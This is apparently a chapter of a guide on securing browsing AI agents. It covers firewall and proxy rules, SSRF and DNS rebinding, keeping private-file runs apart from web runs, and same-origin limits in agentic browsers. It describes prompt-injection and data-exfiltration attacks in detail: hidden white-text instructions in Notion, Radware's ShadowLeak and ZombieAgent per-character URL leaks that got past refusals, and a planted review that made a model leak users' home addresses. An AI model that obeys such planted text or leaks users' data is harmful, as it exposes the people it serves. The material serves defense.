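People most often forget the IPv6 rows. A firewall that blocks only IPv4 addresses still lets the agent reach a router or test server that also has an IPv6 address.

Some internal services have addresses that look public. This is common on IPv6 intranets, and WICG would let administrators mark those addresses as local. Azure's virtual machines also use 168.63.129.16 for some internal services, and that address is outside the ranges above. A company should therefore extend the table with its own internal addresses and those its cloud provider lists.

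Lists of destinations don't cover public websites that trust visitors based on their public IP address. If a supplier's website admits anyone who connects from the company's office, it also admits an agent running there. To prevent this, the agent needs to reach the internet through a different public IP address.

### Why a written rule or an approval isn't enough

The easiest place to put a list of permitted sites is the agent's instructions. In the ticket website experiment, such a list blocked all four kinds of direct request on all seven models. The researchers then planted a concert review claiming that the list now included the administration service. When an ordinary user asked what people thought of the concert, Llama 3.3 70B opened the service and added users' home addresses and phone numbers to its answer. It did this in ten of ten attempts, compared with six of ten without a list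 in the instructions.

The same list reduced the attack's success on GPT-oss 120B from five of ten attempts to none, and the other five models resisted with or without it. Each set of ten attempts ran in one conversation, so the attempts weren't independent, and the rise from six to ten may mean little. Llama 3.3 is also an old model. But the list failed completely on that model, and a user of the website couldn't have known. Vardanyan argues for enforcing such limits in code for this reason, and Soldani calls an instruction in a project file a preference and a permission rule a control.

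Asking the user to approve each address can also fail, because the user may not recognize a dangerous one. *AgentLens* (2026) describes such a flaw in Aider, an open-source coding assistant. An attacker's README file, the text that introduces a software project, presented a cloud metadata address as the location of internal documentation. Aider asked the user whether to open the address and, after the user agreed, requested it without checking where it led. Few people would recognize 169.254.169.254 as a source of credentials, particularly when the README of the project they are working on describes it as documentation.

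### Failures in agents' own lists

A list in the agent's code doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but the code can have mistakes. The agent framework Browser Use has an option called `allowed_domains`, which limits the agent to certain sites. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-300* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, gives an address that got past it:

```text
https://example.com:pass@localhost:8080
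```

In a web address, anything before the `@` is a username and password. If an address had `example.com` before the `@` and port 8080 on the agent's own machine after it, the browser would connect to that port, but Browser Use read `example.com` as the destination and allowed it. The flaw affected versions before 0.1.45 and is listed as medium severity, according to *CVE-2025-47241* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The consequences could be worse than that rating suggests if the agent runs beside an unprotected database.

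A check can also be missing from one of an agent's tools. The Hermes agent's tools for fetching pages and viewing images already refused internal addresses, but its browser did not, so the agent could still use the browser to open the metadata service. The code change *fix(security): add SSRF protection to browser_navigate* added the check to the browser and made it refuse every address if the checking code failed to load. Otherwise, a damaged installation would have run with no protection and no visible error.

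According to Playwright, the `--allowed-origins` option of Playwright MCP isn't a security boundary and doesn't affect redirects, which are replies that send the browser to another address.

### Putting the rule outside the browser

A firewall in the operating system avoids these problems because it checks each connection's actual destination address. It works regardless of how a page spelled the address, whether the user approved it, or which of the agent's tools opened the connection. It also covers an agent that can fetch pages by running commands, without a browser.

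Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend blocking all outgoing connections by default and allowing only the necessary ones. On Linux, this can build on the separate operating-system account that the earlier Playwright setup gives the agent. The following rules let that account, called `agent`, connect only to a proxy on port 3128 of the same machine:

```text
table inet agent_guard {
  chain output {
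    type filter hook output priority 0; policy accept;
    meta skuid "agent" ip daddr 127.0.0.1 tcp dport 3128 accept
    meta skuid "agent" reject
  }
}
```

The proxy then fetches pages for the agent and refuses requests for internal addresses. It has to run under a different account, or the rules would block its connections. The AI application must also use the proxy to reach its model. If the agent's software controls the browser through a local port, that port needs its own `accept` line.

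A proxy alone is not enough, because Chrome by default bypasses it for `localhost` and link-local addresses, including the metadata service's address. The firewall rules above block those direct connections.

The proxy can have flaws too, so it makes sense to add firewall rules that block the proxy's account from reaching the address ranges in the table. The proxy may need an exception for the DNS server.

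### One request through the checks

Suppose the purchasing analyst's agent requests `https://bearings.example/prices` to compare prices. The steps below show how a careful check handles that request. Addresses beginning with 203.0.113, which internet standards reserve for examples, stand in for public ones.

1. **Parse the address.** The scheme is HTTPS, the host is `bearings.example` and the port is 443, the default. The check refuses schemes other than HTTP and HTTPS, and any address that contains a username. It also converts unusual spellings, because `http://2130706433/` is another way to write 127.0.0.1.
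2. **Look up the name.** The domain name system (DNS) returns two addresses, 203.0.113.20 and 203.0.113.21. The check asks for IPv6 addresses as well, but this site has none.
3. **Test every address.** Neither is in a blocked range, so the request may continue.
4. **Connect to an address that passed.** The software connects to 203.0.113.20 without looking up the name again. It still uses the name to verify the site's certificate.
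5. **Start again after a redirect.** The site sends the browser on to `http://stock.bearings.example:8080/`. This name has the addresses 203.0.113.30 and 10.0.4.12. The second is private, so the check refuses the request.

Step 5 ends in a refusal even though one of the two addresses was public, because browsers often try several addresses and use whichever responds first. WICG warns that a check on the chosen address alone may pass on one attempt and fail on the next.

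The timing of the check also matters. The change to Hermes checks the final address after the browser has followed any redirects. That can keep the agent from reading an internal page, but the request has already reached the internal server. If opening the address deletes a user, as on the ticket website, the check can't prevent the deletion.

A proxy makes steps 4 and 5 much easier. The browser normally leaves the DNS lookup to the proxy, so the same program checks the address and connects to it. If a page redirects to another site, the browser sends the proxy a new request, which goes through the same checks. When a tool instead approves an address and then hands it to a browser, the browser may repeat the lookup and get a different result, or follow a redirect, without another check.

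### Names that change their address

DNS rebinding defeats a check that looks up a name separately from the browser. The attacker owns a domain name, such as `offers.example`, and controls its DNS server. The server marks each answer as valid for only a second.

When the agent's tool looks up the name, it gets 203.0.113.50 and approves the request. The browser then looks up the name again to open the page and gets 192.168.1.1, the address of the user's router. Connecting to the address that passed the test, as in step 4, prevents this because there is no second lookup.

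A page can also use rebinding after it has loaded, without involving the model. A script on `offers.example` waits until the name resolves to the router's address, then requests another page from the same name and port. Because the origin hasn't changed, the same-origin policy lets the script read the router's reply.

In this second version, the browser sends any cookies it has for `offers.example` but none for the router. The attack therefore works best against services that don't require a login, which an agent in a clean profile can also read. These services can counter the attack by refusing requests for unfamiliar hostnames. HTTPS also helps, because the router has no valid certificate for `offers.example`.

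To guard against DNS rebinding, WICG requires browsers to check the actual address at every new connection. A firewall that blocks the internal ranges stops both versions of the attack, whatever the browser does.

### Choosing where the agent runs

The agent's location determines how much there is to block:

| Location | Internal addresses within reach | Main precaution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User's laptop | Programs on the laptop, the home or office network, and the company network through a VPN | A firewall rule for the agent's account |
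| Machine on a separate network segment | Programs on that machine, and anything the segment's router lets through | Rules on the router that block every other internal network |
| Company's own cloud account | Programs on the machine, its metadata service, and any connected company network | A machine with no cloud permissions, on a network of its own |
| Provider's remote browser | The provider's systems, if it hasn't blocked them | The provider's assurances, and a test |

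A laptop is the hardest to secure because it moves between networks. The same address may belong to a television at home and a file server at the office. A VPN can also connect the laptop to the company's network from anywhere, and it usually does so for every program on the laptop, including the agent.

A separate segment is a part of the network that a router or firewall isolates from the rest. In a small office, a spare computer on the guest Wi-Fi may be enough if the router keeps guests away from other devices. A hijacked agent can't easily change rules on a router it doesn't control, but it may be able to open the router's settings page, so that page needs blocking too. The router can't block connections to loopback addresses, because they never leave the agent's machine.

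Cloud firewalls have a similar gap. AWS's security groups, the usual network rules for its virtual machines, don't filter requests to the metadata service. The owner can turn the service off, block it with a firewall on the machine, or give the machine no permissions, so the service has no credentials to supply. Removing the permissions is the most reliable option because it doesn't depend on blocking anything.

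A provider's remote browser keeps the agent off the user's own network unless someone builds a tunnel into that network. The provider has to protect its metadata service and other customers' machines, and the user can check this protection only from outside. For public research, a remote browser is still usually the easiest way to keep the agent off an office network.

According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the agent Gemini Spark may work in the user's own Chrome or in a separate remote browser. In the user's Chrome, it can access all the sites the user can, presumably including those on the intranet. A company that relies on the remote browser for isolation would need to prevent Spark from using the user's Chrome.

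### What Chrome's Local Network Access permission covers

Since version 142, released in late 2025, Chrome has required public websites to get the user's permission before contacting devices on the local network or programs on the user's machine. This feature, called Local Network Access, is meant to protect routers and other devices from forged requests and to make it harder for websites to identify people by the devices around them (Chrome for Developers, 2025). Chao (2026), in *Intent to Ship*, announced that Chrome 145 would split the permission in two, so that a site could have access to the user's printer without also reaching programs on the computer.

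This permission is useful in an agent's browser because a script on a hostile page can attack a router without the model's help. It applies when a page's script sends a request to an internal address and when the page loads an image or embedded frame from one.

But Chrome's permission prompt doesn't apply when the browser opens an internal address directly as a page. Thompson (2025), in *Intent to Ship*, confirmed that users could still go to their router's settings without a prompt, and Chrome still didn't restrict this in February 2026 (Chromestatus, 2026, *Intent to Ship*). An agent normally visits a site by opening it as a page, so the permission probably won't stop an agent that follows an instruction to open `http://192.168.1.1/`.

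Google's *Chrome Security* describes a separate safeguard for Chrome's built-in agent. A fixed check that doesn't rely on the model restricts the web addresses it generates to known, public ones. Google introduced this check to stop the agent from leaking data through made-up addresses, but it should also block made-up internal addresses. Other agents that run in Chrome may not have it.

A proxy running on the same machine as the browser can weaken Chrome's permission. Chromium treats a page that arrives through a proxy as if it came from the proxy's own address, so every public page counts as local and can contact other local addresses without a prompt. This is acceptable in the setup above because the proxy and firewall block those addresses anyway. If a local proxy is added for some other purpose, Chrome's permission can't be relied on to block them.

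Chromium also doesn't apply the permission to HTML files opened from disk, or to pages on the local network that contact programs on the user's machine. Administrators can use the `LocalNetworkAccessBlockedForUrls` policy to deny the permission to particular sites without asking the user. This policy is a good addition for an agent's browser, but the firewall still has to be the main barrier between the agent and internal networks.

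### Letting the agent open a local test server

Developers often want an agent to open the website they are building, which usually runs on their own machine. In OpenAI's example, a developer has Codex open `http://localhost:3000/settings`, reproduce a layout problem and fix it. Blocking all loopback addresses would prevent this.

The exception should cover one host and one port. In the firewall rules above, this line goes before the `reject` line:

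```text
meta skuid "agent" ip daddr 127.0.0.1 tcp dport 3000 accept
```

The port matters because an exception for all of `localhost` would also let the agent connect to other programs on the machine, such as a database on port 5432 or a browser with remote debugging on port 9222. It is best to give the agent `http://127.0.0.1:3000`, since `localhost` can also mean the IPv6 address `::1`, which this line doesn't allow. The developer should delete the line when the task ends, because another program may use port 3000 later.

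Some agents have their own settings for such exceptions. OpenClaw's *Browser control* describes two ways to relax the browser's default block on private addresses. The user can add an exception for an exact host such as `localhost`, or set `dangerouslyAllowPrivateNetwork` to `true`, which allows private addresses in general. Allowing only an exact host is much safer, although a firewall may still have to limit the port.

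OpenClaw also has a list of blocked names that overrides every exception. In this list, `*.example.com` blocks the subdomains of `example.com` but not `example.com` itself, so someone who wants to block a whole company domain has to enter both.

Even a narrow exception can give the agent access to more than the test server. Many test servers forward some requests to another system, such as a shared database with real customer records, so the agent could reach that system through port 3000 without breaking any firewall rule. A test server with invented data and no connection to company systems avoids this, and also lets the agent read public documentation in the same session without exposing anything private.

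### A separate agent for the intranet

Blocking internal networks is most disruptive where staff want an agent to read the intranet. If the analyst's firm hosts its purchasing system and document store on its own network, five of the 20 weekly tasks need an internal address, and the block doesn't affect the other 15.

Giving the public research agent access to the intranet would put private data within reach of every hostile page it visits. A second agent can handle internal pages on a machine that can reach only the service that runs the model and, through a proxy, the few named intranet hosts it needs. Loopback addresses and the metadata service stay blocked for both agents.

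An injected instruction can still reach the intranet agent, because internal pages often contain text from outside, such as customers' support requests. With no route to the open web, the agent can't send what it reads to an attacker's server. It could still change or delete something on the intranet, so its account there should be read-only. The model's provider also receives the internal pages the agent reads, unless the company runs the model itself.

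The company can reduce the danger at its source by requiring a login on internal services. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend this for administration pages, which shouldn't trust visitors just because of where they connect from. Adding logins takes time on a network with many old devices, and some printers and machine controllers may never support them. The firewall rules protect devices without logins from the agent.

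Tasks that combine internal material with the open web still need both agents, and someone has to decide what may pass between them. The same problem arises when private documents come through a connector.

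## Researching with both private documents and the open web

Three of the purchasing analyst's 20 weekly tasks combine company documents with the open web. A clean browser doesn't make those tasks safe, because the documents reach the agent through a connector or an upload. A run that handles both the documents and the web has the lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out.

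### How a search can leak a document

Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* describes a test of ChatGPT's deep research, a feature that reads sources for several minutes and then writes a report. The blogger connected it to Linear, where software teams track tasks in tickets, and to a home-made server that logged every query. OpenAI allowed such a server only two operations, search and fetch, so the agent could not change or delete anything. But whoever runs the server receives the search terms. In a demonstration with planted instructions, the agent collected details of a live service and its credentials from several tickets and sent them in one query.

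A web address can carry data in the same way, as in the Trail of Bits attack. OpenAI's guide for developers who use deep research gives the example of an agent that reads a sales lead's record in a company's customer database and then searches the web for the lead's employer. One result is an attacker's page with an instruction in invisible text to attach the record to the next search. The agent does so, which sends the lead's name and email address outside the company.

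An agent's web queries can also reveal private facts when nobody has planted anything. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) built 1,001 research tasks, most of which alternate between invented company documents and public web pages. They then showed another model only the agent's web queries and asked it to work out what the company's documents contained.

In one task, the agent has to find out how much online traffic grew in 2020 at a retailer called Lee's Market. It searches the web twice without success, then finds the answer, 15%, in an internal file. The next question depends on that figure, so the agent's next web query mentions 15%. No single query reveals the retailer's growth, but someone who sees all three in order can infer it. Gurung and colleagues call this the mosaic effect. The observer could be a search provider, a company that logs the traffic, or a browser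 extension.

They measured the leaks with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, in several versions:

| Version of the model | Tasks solved completely | Tasks in which the queries revealed private facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained only to solve the tasks | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained to solve them without leaking | 58.1% | 6.5% |
| The same, with software removing all names from queries | 52.6% | 1.1% |

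Training the model only to complete its tasks made the leaks worse, partly because the model searched more. The privacy training added a penalty whenever a classifier judged that a batch of queries revealed private information, alone or together with earlier ones. Telling the original model to be careful reduced the leaks only to 25.5%, and the effect of such an instruction varied widely across six models.

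These rates are probably higher than a typical company would see, because Gurung and colleagues designed the tasks to induce leaks and their observer saw every query. But a better observer infers more. When Claude Opus 4.7 read the privacy-trained model's queries for 100 of the tasks, it recovered private facts in 14.3% of them, about twice as many as the original observer.

### Notion, ShadowLeak and the fixes that followed

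Notion, a service for notes and company documents, released autonomous agents in September 2025. Willison noted in *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents* that a report of a data leak came the next day. CodeIntegrity had made a PDF that looked like customer feedback but contained instructions in white text on a white background. When a user asked for a summary, the agent read the company's client list, joined the clients' names and annual revenue figures into one string, and added it to a web address on the attacker's domain. It then passed the address to its web search tool. Schneier reproduced the instructions in *Abusing Notion’s AI Agent for Data Theft* and wrote that no AI agent was secure against such attacks.

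The user uploaded the attacker's text, so the agent didn't have to visit a hostile page. The attack used the web only to send data out. Notion responded within days, according to The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025). It improved its detection of hidden instructions, required users to approve suspicious or model-generated links, and let administrators turn off the agents' web access. Turning off web access blocks that route, while the other two changes depend on a filter or a person noticing the problem. In January 2026 Breached.company listed Notion AI among four products with newly disclosed data leaks.

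Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's deep research. The security company sent the victim an email about a restructuring, with hidden instructions to find an employee's name and address in the inbox and submit them to a "compliance validation system". The victim later asked for research on the day's emails. The agent read the message and opened the attacker's web address with the data attached. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's firewall and browser could not block it.

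Radware needed several attempts because the agent refused a plain request to send out personal data and often failed to open the suspicious address. The version that worked told the agent to keep trying and, supposedly for security, to convert the data to Base64, a standard way of rewriting data as letters and digits. This version succeeded every time in repeated tests. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August.

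OpenAI then restricted ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as it found them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* gets around this with a list of ready-made addresses, one for each letter and digit. To send "zvika", the agent opens the address ending in z, then the one ending in v, and so on. To keep the characters in order, Radware prepared a separate set for each position, so a block of ten characters needs 360 addresses, which fit easily into an email. Radware reported the flaw in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

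OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes a stricter check. ChatGPT now opens an address automatically only if OpenAI's web crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. Otherwise, the agent has to look elsewhere or the user has to approve the address. This works better than a list of trusted sites, since a trusted site may redirect the browser to an attacker's site.

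Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* calls the check a significant improvement but notes that an attacker can still assign a letter or digit to each of 36 pages that the crawler has indexed. An attacker with a large website could use thousands of pages to send more data with each request. The blog proposes that an agent not open the same address twice in a session. That would hinder the simple version of the attack, but for short strings an attacker could get around it with Radware's method of using separate addresses for each character position.

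Claude had a similar weakness in 2026. Its tool for fetching pages refused addresses Claude had made up, but followed links on pages it had already fetched. According to Willison, Ayush Paul built a site that asked AI assistants to find their user's profile by clicking through alphabetical links, and he learned the user's name, home city and employer from the links they followed. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links. In May, Willison described a leak in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send emails to the user's own inbox without approval. If an email contained an image from an attacker's server, opening the email sent the data to that server.

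Each fix closed one route, but an attacker could look for another because the private data and the hostile text were still in the same run. Keeping private data and the web in separate runs removes the whole class of attack.

### Running the public research first

OpenAI's deep research guide recommends that developers working with sensitive data run the public web research first, then make a second call that can read the private source but not the web. Yet the guide opens with sample code that gives a single request both web search and access to two stores of uploaded files. A developer who copies that code and fills the stores with confidential documents gets the combination that the guide's safety section warns about.

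With the separation, the procedure looks like this:

1. **Write the public brief without the files.** A person writes the questions from general knowledge of the topic. The brief shouldn't contain figures, names or phrases from the confidential documents, because anything in it may appear in a search.
2. **Run the public agent.** It works in a clean or remote browser, with connectors and memory off and internal networks blocked.
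3. **Save the result as plain text.** The folder should hold the agent's summary and the text of every page it used, with the address and date of each. The full text matters because the private run can't go back for a detail that the summary left out.
4. **Start a new session for the private run.** It can read the confidential files and the saved folder. It has no web search, no way to fetch addresses, and no tool that can send or publish anything. If it can run code, that code must not have internet access either.
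5. **Read the private result with images and links disabled.** The result may contain an address with private data in it, and opening the address would send the data out.
6. **Put new questions to a new public run.** A person writes them, as in step 1. The private session never gets web access, not even for one quick search.

The private run still reads untrusted text, but it has no way to send data to an attacker. Willison has called exfiltration routes generally the easiest part of the trifecta to remove, which is true for an agent that only needs to read a folder but not for one on the open web. The company that runs the model still receives the confidential files.

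Two of the analyst's three mixed tasks fit this order easily. To compare last quarter's purchases with market prices, the first agent collects the prices and the second compares them with the firm's records. For a negotiator's brief, the first agent gathers recent news and the second reads the contract. Finding cheaper substitutes for parts in an unreleased product is harder, because nobody knows what to search for until they have read the parts list.

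### Why the reverse order leaks

If the agent reads the parts list and then searches the web in the same session, a hostile page can include instructions to disclose the list, which is already in the agent's context. Even if every page is harmless, the agent writes its searches with the list in context, as in the *MosaicLeaks* tasks, so the searches themselves can reveal what the list contains.

Starting a new session for the web search doesn't help if the agent that read the private documents writes the queries. The search agent can't see those documents, but it receives whatever the first agent put in the queries, which might include an exact part number and the product's name.

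For developers who read the private data first anyway, OpenAI suggests having a separate model check each outgoing request for leaks. OpenAI's sample instructions give the checking model one request at a time, so it could easily miss private facts that are revealed only by several requests together. Checking the whole list of requests at once would be better, though the model can still make mistakes.

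For the unreleased product, the analyst could write queries by hand that fit many products. A query such as "stainless steel ball valves, 25 mm, rated for 40 bar" reveals much less than the part number. The agent would return more candidates than the analyst needs, and the private run could use the confidential specification to narrow them down.

### What a hostile page can still do in the private run

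The public result may contain instructions from a page that hijacked the first agent. Summarizing the result doesn't reliably remove them, because the hijacked agent writes the summary. The saved pages may also contain hidden text.

In the private run, an attacker's instructions in the saved pages can't send anything out directly, but they can make the agent favour a certain company or leave out a lawsuit. They can also make the agent add a link to the final report, labelled as a source, with confidential figures in the address. If a reader clicks on it, the attacker receives the figures. The result should therefore be plain text, and a person should check important claims against the saved pages.

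Instructions can outlast the run if the agent has a memory. In Radware's tests, a shared file made ChatGPT save a rule to read a certain email from the attacker before every answer and follow its instructions. Later chats then leaked data too. The private run should therefore have memory turned off, like the public one.

Confidential files need the same suspicion as web pages, because many company documents come from outside. They can also contain prompt injections left over from earlier tests. During the deep research test, ChatGPT found an old injection that Embrace The Red's author had left in a ticket to test a different agent, and began looking for a way to post a message on Slack.

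### Other arrangements and what they guarantee

Some tasks need more movement between the files and the web than separate runs allow. Other arrangements protect against part of the danger:

| Arrangement | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person approves every query and address | No request leaves without someone seeing it | The person may not recognize disguised or scattered data |
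| The agent fixes its queries before it reads any results | Web pages can't add queries | The queries may reveal private facts by themselves |
| A model without tools reads each page and fills in fixed fields | Web pages can't start an action or pass on instructions | The fields may contain false values |
| The agent reads only stored copies of pages | No request reaches a website's owner | Copies may be old, and whoever stores them sees the requests |

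Human approval is the simplest safeguard to add. According to Notion's *Custom Agents security features*, an agent pauses for the user's approval when it generates an address that wasn't in the user's original prompt. A person can spot a long string of random letters at the end of an address, but is less likely to notice that 30 ordinary links spell out a password.

It is easier to approve the whole list of queries before the agent runs any of them. The person reads the list once and can see what the queries reveal together. If the software then blocks any query that isn't on it, a hostile page can't add new ones. This does not work in every product. OpenAI's deep research models require developers to turn off approvals for connectors to private sources, so a person can only step in between runs.

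The separate reading model takes more work but gives a stronger guarantee. It applies an idea from Willison that *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls the dual LLM pattern. One model plans the work and can use tools, but it never receives untrusted text. A second model reads that text and has no tools. Ordinary software passes values between them, and the planning model can refer to a value by a label, such as `$VAR`, without reading it.

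For research, the reading model could fill in a form for each page. The form might have fields for a company from a list of five, a year, a revenue figure, and whether the page mentions a lawsuit. The software rejects anything else, so if a page contains the sentence "ignore your instructions and open this address", no field can hold it. A free-text field for comments would let instructions through.

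A hostile page can still supply a wrong revenue figure. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses this design mathematically and finds that an injection can't add a tool call but can cause a wrong answer, which the agent then uses. In one of the paper's examples, the reading model receives private notes along with a hostile email and quotes the notes in a reply, which the agent sends. The reading model should therefore receive only the untrusted page, not the confidential files.

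Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, limits browsing to stored copies of web pages. OpenAI introduced it in business products and extended it to personal accounts in June 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), browsing in this mode sends no live requests outside the company's network. If a page tells ChatGPT to open a web address containing private data, the attacker's server receives nothing.

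Lockdown Mode is of little use for long research because it turns off deep research and agent mode. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns that search results may be missing or out of date. Injections can still make answers wrong, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee that data can't leak, particularly through connected apps. In managed company workspaces, the mode doesn't turn off every app automatically, so an administrator has to decide which ones to allow. People with personal accounts can also switch it off for a single chat. The mode suits someone discussing a confidential document who wants to look up a few well-known facts.

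Written instructions to the model offer the weakest guarantee. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested attacks that disguise the theft of a secret as something else. Telling the model not to reveal the secret "in any form" reduced their success rate from 31.9% to zero, but they succeeded 48.8% of the time when the instructions listed particular behaviours without that phrase. ChatGPT leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, although the same attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time against the model that developers use. The paper doesn't establish why, but a company that builds its own research agent can't assume that the model comes with ChatGPT's protections.

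### An acquisition study with 40 sources and 12 files

In this invented example, the analyst's firm is considering buying one of its suppliers, a valve maker. The study uses 40 public sources and 12 confidential files from the seller, including accounts and customer contracts.

A search for the supplier's name and "acquisition" could reveal the plan, so the public brief calls for eight sources on each of five valve makers, including the supplier. The 32 sources on the other four companies conceal which one the firm is interested in and provide figures for comparison.

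| | Public run | Private run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the agent reads | The brief and 40 public sources | 12 confidential files, the public summary and the text of the 40 sources |
| What it can contact | The public web | Only the service that runs the model |
| What it produces | A summary and 40 saved pages | A memo for the board and a list of open questions |
| What a hijacked agent could leak | The brief | Nothing directly, but the memo could contain a harmful link |

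The public run passes the summary and the 40 saved pages to the private run, which passes nothing back. The private run reads 53 documents in all and can answer any question whose answer is in them, such as whether the target's confidential accounts match its published ones or whether its profit margin is higher than its competitors'.

One of the contracts, which ends in March, shows that a pump maker accounts for 38% of the target's sales. The board will want to know whether that customer is looking for another supplier. None of the 40 sources covers pump makers, so the private agent can only add the question to its list.

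An agent with web access would probably have searched for both companies' names with the word "contract", revealing a confidential relationship to the search provider. The analyst instead writes a second public brief asking for recent results and supplier announcements from six pump makers, including the customer. The new findings go into the folder, and the private run can continue with them because it still cannot send anything out.

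The analyst should write that brief from scratch rather than paste in the private agent's question. If one of the 53 documents has hijacked the agent, its questions may contain disguised confidential figures, and copying them into a public run would give the attacker a way to extract those figures. Someone who saw both briefs might guess that the firm is studying the valve business but wouldn't learn about the 38% or the March deadline.

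### What separate runs cost

Separating private and public research mainly slows down follow-up questions. A researcher with access to both sources can look up a surprising figure immediately, but with separate runs, a person has to brief and start another public run. Radware estimated that a deep research run takes five to 30 minutes, so four rounds of follow-up questions could add up to two hours, plus the time to write the briefs.

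How often an agent needs to move between private files and the web depends on the work. Gurung and colleagues, looking for tasks to adapt, found that an existing set of 100 business research tasks required little of this movement. An agent could research the two parts in parallel. One task, for example, was to explain how a retailer could use a food safety regulation to gain customers' trust. The regulation is public and the retailer's situation is in its files, so separate runs would lose little. The tasks are synthetic, and real investigations may depend more on follow-up questions, but these tasks suggest that many ordinary reports don't need such questions.

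Gurung and colleagues had to build tasks in which each answer leads to the next question. Some begin with a private document, continue on the web and end with another private document. With separate runs, a person would have to write the web question for each of these tasks. A chain that returns to the web three times, each time with a new private fact, would need three public runs. If most of the work consists of such chains, a reading model with fixed fields may be worth building.

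Collecting more in the first public run reduces the number of repeat runs. In the acquisition study, the first brief could have included the valve makers' main customer industries, which any buyer would want to know. The public run would then take longer and collect some unused material, but that is less work than starting another run after the private agent finds a gap.

The manual transfer also makes mistakes more likely. Someone in a hurry may paste a paragraph from a contract into the public brief, or turn on web search in the private session to get a quick answer. Software can do part of the work by automatically copying the public folder into each private session, but it shouldn't copy anything in the other direction. It can also start each private session with web tools disabled, so nobody has to remember to turn them off.

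## Limiting an agent that must stay signed in

Five of the purchasing analyst's 20 weekly tasks take place inside an account, so the agent needs a working login while it reads text from strangers. An emailed quotation or a comment on a supplier's portal can contain hidden instructions. Giving the agent a limited token or its own account restricts what it can do with the login. Several research groups have tried to restore more of the protection that isolation provides by controlling which text can influence a signed-in agent and where it can send what it reads.

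### How much of the same-origin policy survives

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington tested seven products in late January and early February 2026 for their paper *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. They put harmless statements, such as which animals "Alice" liked, on pages at two different domains and asked each agent about them. Some pages contained an iframe, a frame that displays content from another page, often on a different site. Many adverts are shown in iframes.

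| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into pages when asked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
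| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The first four products could read another site's frame and type into the page around it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner used these abilities on Atlas to steal a frame's contents. When the user asked for a summary, instructions on the page told the agent to include the frame's text and enter the summary in a form, which then submitted itself. The same-origin policy would have stopped a script on the page from reading the frame.

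A hostile frame also succeeded in stealing from the page that displayed it. This is the greater worry, because sites with private data often refuse to appear inside other sites' pages, but many of them show adverts.

Claude, Comet and Gemini refused to follow the simple instructions that the researchers planted, so the study shows only that the preconditions for a theft existed in those three products. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack, and the other three vendors hadn't answered by publication.

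Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) later supplied the evidence that OpenAI had found missing. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, they had agents handle private information on one page and then visit a second page with planted instructions. Their counts for Atlas, running GPT-5.5, add up to 99 thefts in 150 runs.

In an online summary from April 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner described the more powerful agents as riskier. They warned particularly about Claude's extension, which could run its own JavaScript in any page. Like Atlas, it could also read a password that the browser displayed as dots. Brave, Edge and Firefox had fewer agent features and stronger security. Edge's Copilot read every open tab, but it couldn't type what it read into a hostile page.

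The products have changed since then, and OpenAI has retired Atlas, so the table is a poor guide to what to install today. The link between capability and risk should last longer, because a hijacked agent can misuse any ability that helps its user. The study's advice was to avoid these browsers for now, which doesn't help someone whose task requires one.

### Counting the sites an agent has read

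Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to the agent itself. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content has entered the chat, and the length of that list would determine what the agent may contact:

- With no origins on the list, the agent may send requests anywhere.
- With one origin, it may send requests only to that origin.
- With several, it may send none, because nobody can tell which of them influenced the model.

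Each attached file counts as its own origin. In the attack that began with a hostile gist, the list would have included the gist's origin from the start, so the browser would have blocked the second site, where the user had an account.

The rule suits most of the analyst's account tasks. An agent that downloads invoices from the supplier portal has no reason to contact any other site. But the rule makes ordinary research almost impossible, because after reading one distributor's prices, the agent couldn't open the next distributor's page. Trail of Bits would allow a web search only while the list is empty. The results would then count as several origins, so the agent couldn't open any of them. Signing in can also fail, since many sites send users to a different origin for the login.

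The analyst can get much of this protection without a new browser. The proxy that blocks internal addresses can also limit the agent to the portal by refusing every hostname except the portal's. Finding the hostnames that the portal uses for logins and downloads takes some trial and error.

Chrome has a looser version called Agent Origin Sets, which limits the agent to sites related to its task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how Chrome determines which sites are related and whether a hostile page could influence the result.

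None of these limits stops a theft within one site. When Trail of Bits hijacked an agent through an Instagram message, the agent could use Instagram's own chat to send what it had collected.

### Asking before data moves between sites

Wang and colleagues take a more permissive approach with SOPGuard, which they built into the open-source browser BrowserOS. It lets the agent visit many sites but interrupts when data from one is about to enter another:

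1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the text with the page's origin.
2. When the agent writes something new, such as a summary, the new text inherits the labels of everything that went into it.
3. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the labels with that page's origin.
4. If any label differs, a pop-up names the origins and asks the user to approve or deny the action.

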